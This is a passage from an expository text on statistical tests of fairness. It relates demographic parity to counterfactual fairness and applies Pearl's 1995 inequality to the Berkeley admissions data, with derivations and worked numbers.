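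Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 classifiers trained with a penalty based on the ordinary experiment, and nearly half exceeded 0.05 on the measure. Classifiers trained directly on the measure, with separately randomised names, almost always stayed below 0.05.

Their design requires the name to be the only sign of race in the CV, which they consider plausible only for highly standardised applications. The measure also averages over applicants, so increases and decreases can cancel. When both deciders are programs that anyone can rerun, the auditor can avoid this by computing all four decisions for each CV. Separate randomisation is more useful when the deciders are people.

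### Refuting a claim of fairness

Some tests do not estimate an effect at all. They check whether the data contradict a claim that a decision is fair.

Demographic parity can be tested without individual counterfactuals, although researchers have debated how closely it is related to counterfactual fairness. Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter (2023) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. They also found that simple benchmark methods outperformed three published methods for counterfactual fairness.

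The first half of the claim holds if A shares no hidden common causes with the features. Let Ŷ be the prediction and Ŷ(1) the prediction with A set to 1. Averaging the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group 0 gives

P(Ŷ(1) = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 0).

Without hidden common causes, group 0 would have received the same distribution of predictions with A = 1 as group 1 actually does, so

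P(Ŷ(1) = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1).

The two right-hand sides are therefore equal, which is demographic parity. Under this assumption, a predictor with unequal group rates cannot be counterfactually fair, and showing this requires no generated samples. The argument fails if region determines both religion and schooling, because raw test scores are then counterfactually fair but differ by ten points between the groups.

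Silva's jointly normal counterexample refutes the second half, because the modification works only for one chosen pairing of people across groups. Silva is right about the definitions, but Rosenblatt and Witter are closer to right about practice, because many of the published scores measure little more than parity.

Predictions can also satisfy parity and still be unfair in other ways. Plečko and Bareinboim give an example in which an indirect effect of 14 points and a spurious effect of the same size cancel exactly. They also prove that, in a linear model with randomly chosen coefficients, the direct, indirect and spurious effects are almost never all zero for the most accurate linear predictor with equal group averages.

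In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions Data*, Sourbh Bhadane and colleagues (2025) test whether sex influences admission only through the choice of department. Their tests are based on an inequality that Pearl published in 1995. Unlike the standard fairness model, they allow hidden common causes of department and admission, such as ability, but they still assume that sex shares no hidden causes with either.

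Under the claim, each applicant has a fixed decision that department d would make about them, whatever their sex. The share of men who apply to d and get in cannot exceed the share of all applicants whom d would admit, and the same limit holds for women. Likewise, the share of either sex who apply to d and fail cannot exceed the share whom d would reject. These two limits add up to 1, so for every department

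max over sex of P(apply to d and admitted | sex) + max over sex of P(apply to d and rejected | sex) ≤ 1.

Suppose 80% of men applied to one department and were admitted, while 80% of women applied to the same department and were rejected. The two proportions would add up to 1.6, and no hidden differences in ability could reconcile that with the claim.

At Berkeley, the largest sum among the six departments is 0.32, for department C, so the test does not refute the claim. No pattern of admissions could have refuted it, because the sum can never exceed the share of men who applied to the department plus the share of women who did, which is at most 0.44 in these data. The departments could have admitted every man and rejected every woman without violating the inequality.

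The test becomes much stricter if we assume that no hidden cause affects both department and admission. The claim then implies equal admission rates for men and women within every department. But Department A admitted 82% of 108 female applicants and 62% of 825 male applicants, a difference about five times its standard error. The department may have preferred women, or the assumption may be false, for instance because only women with outstanding records applied there. Admission counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but the applicants' files might.
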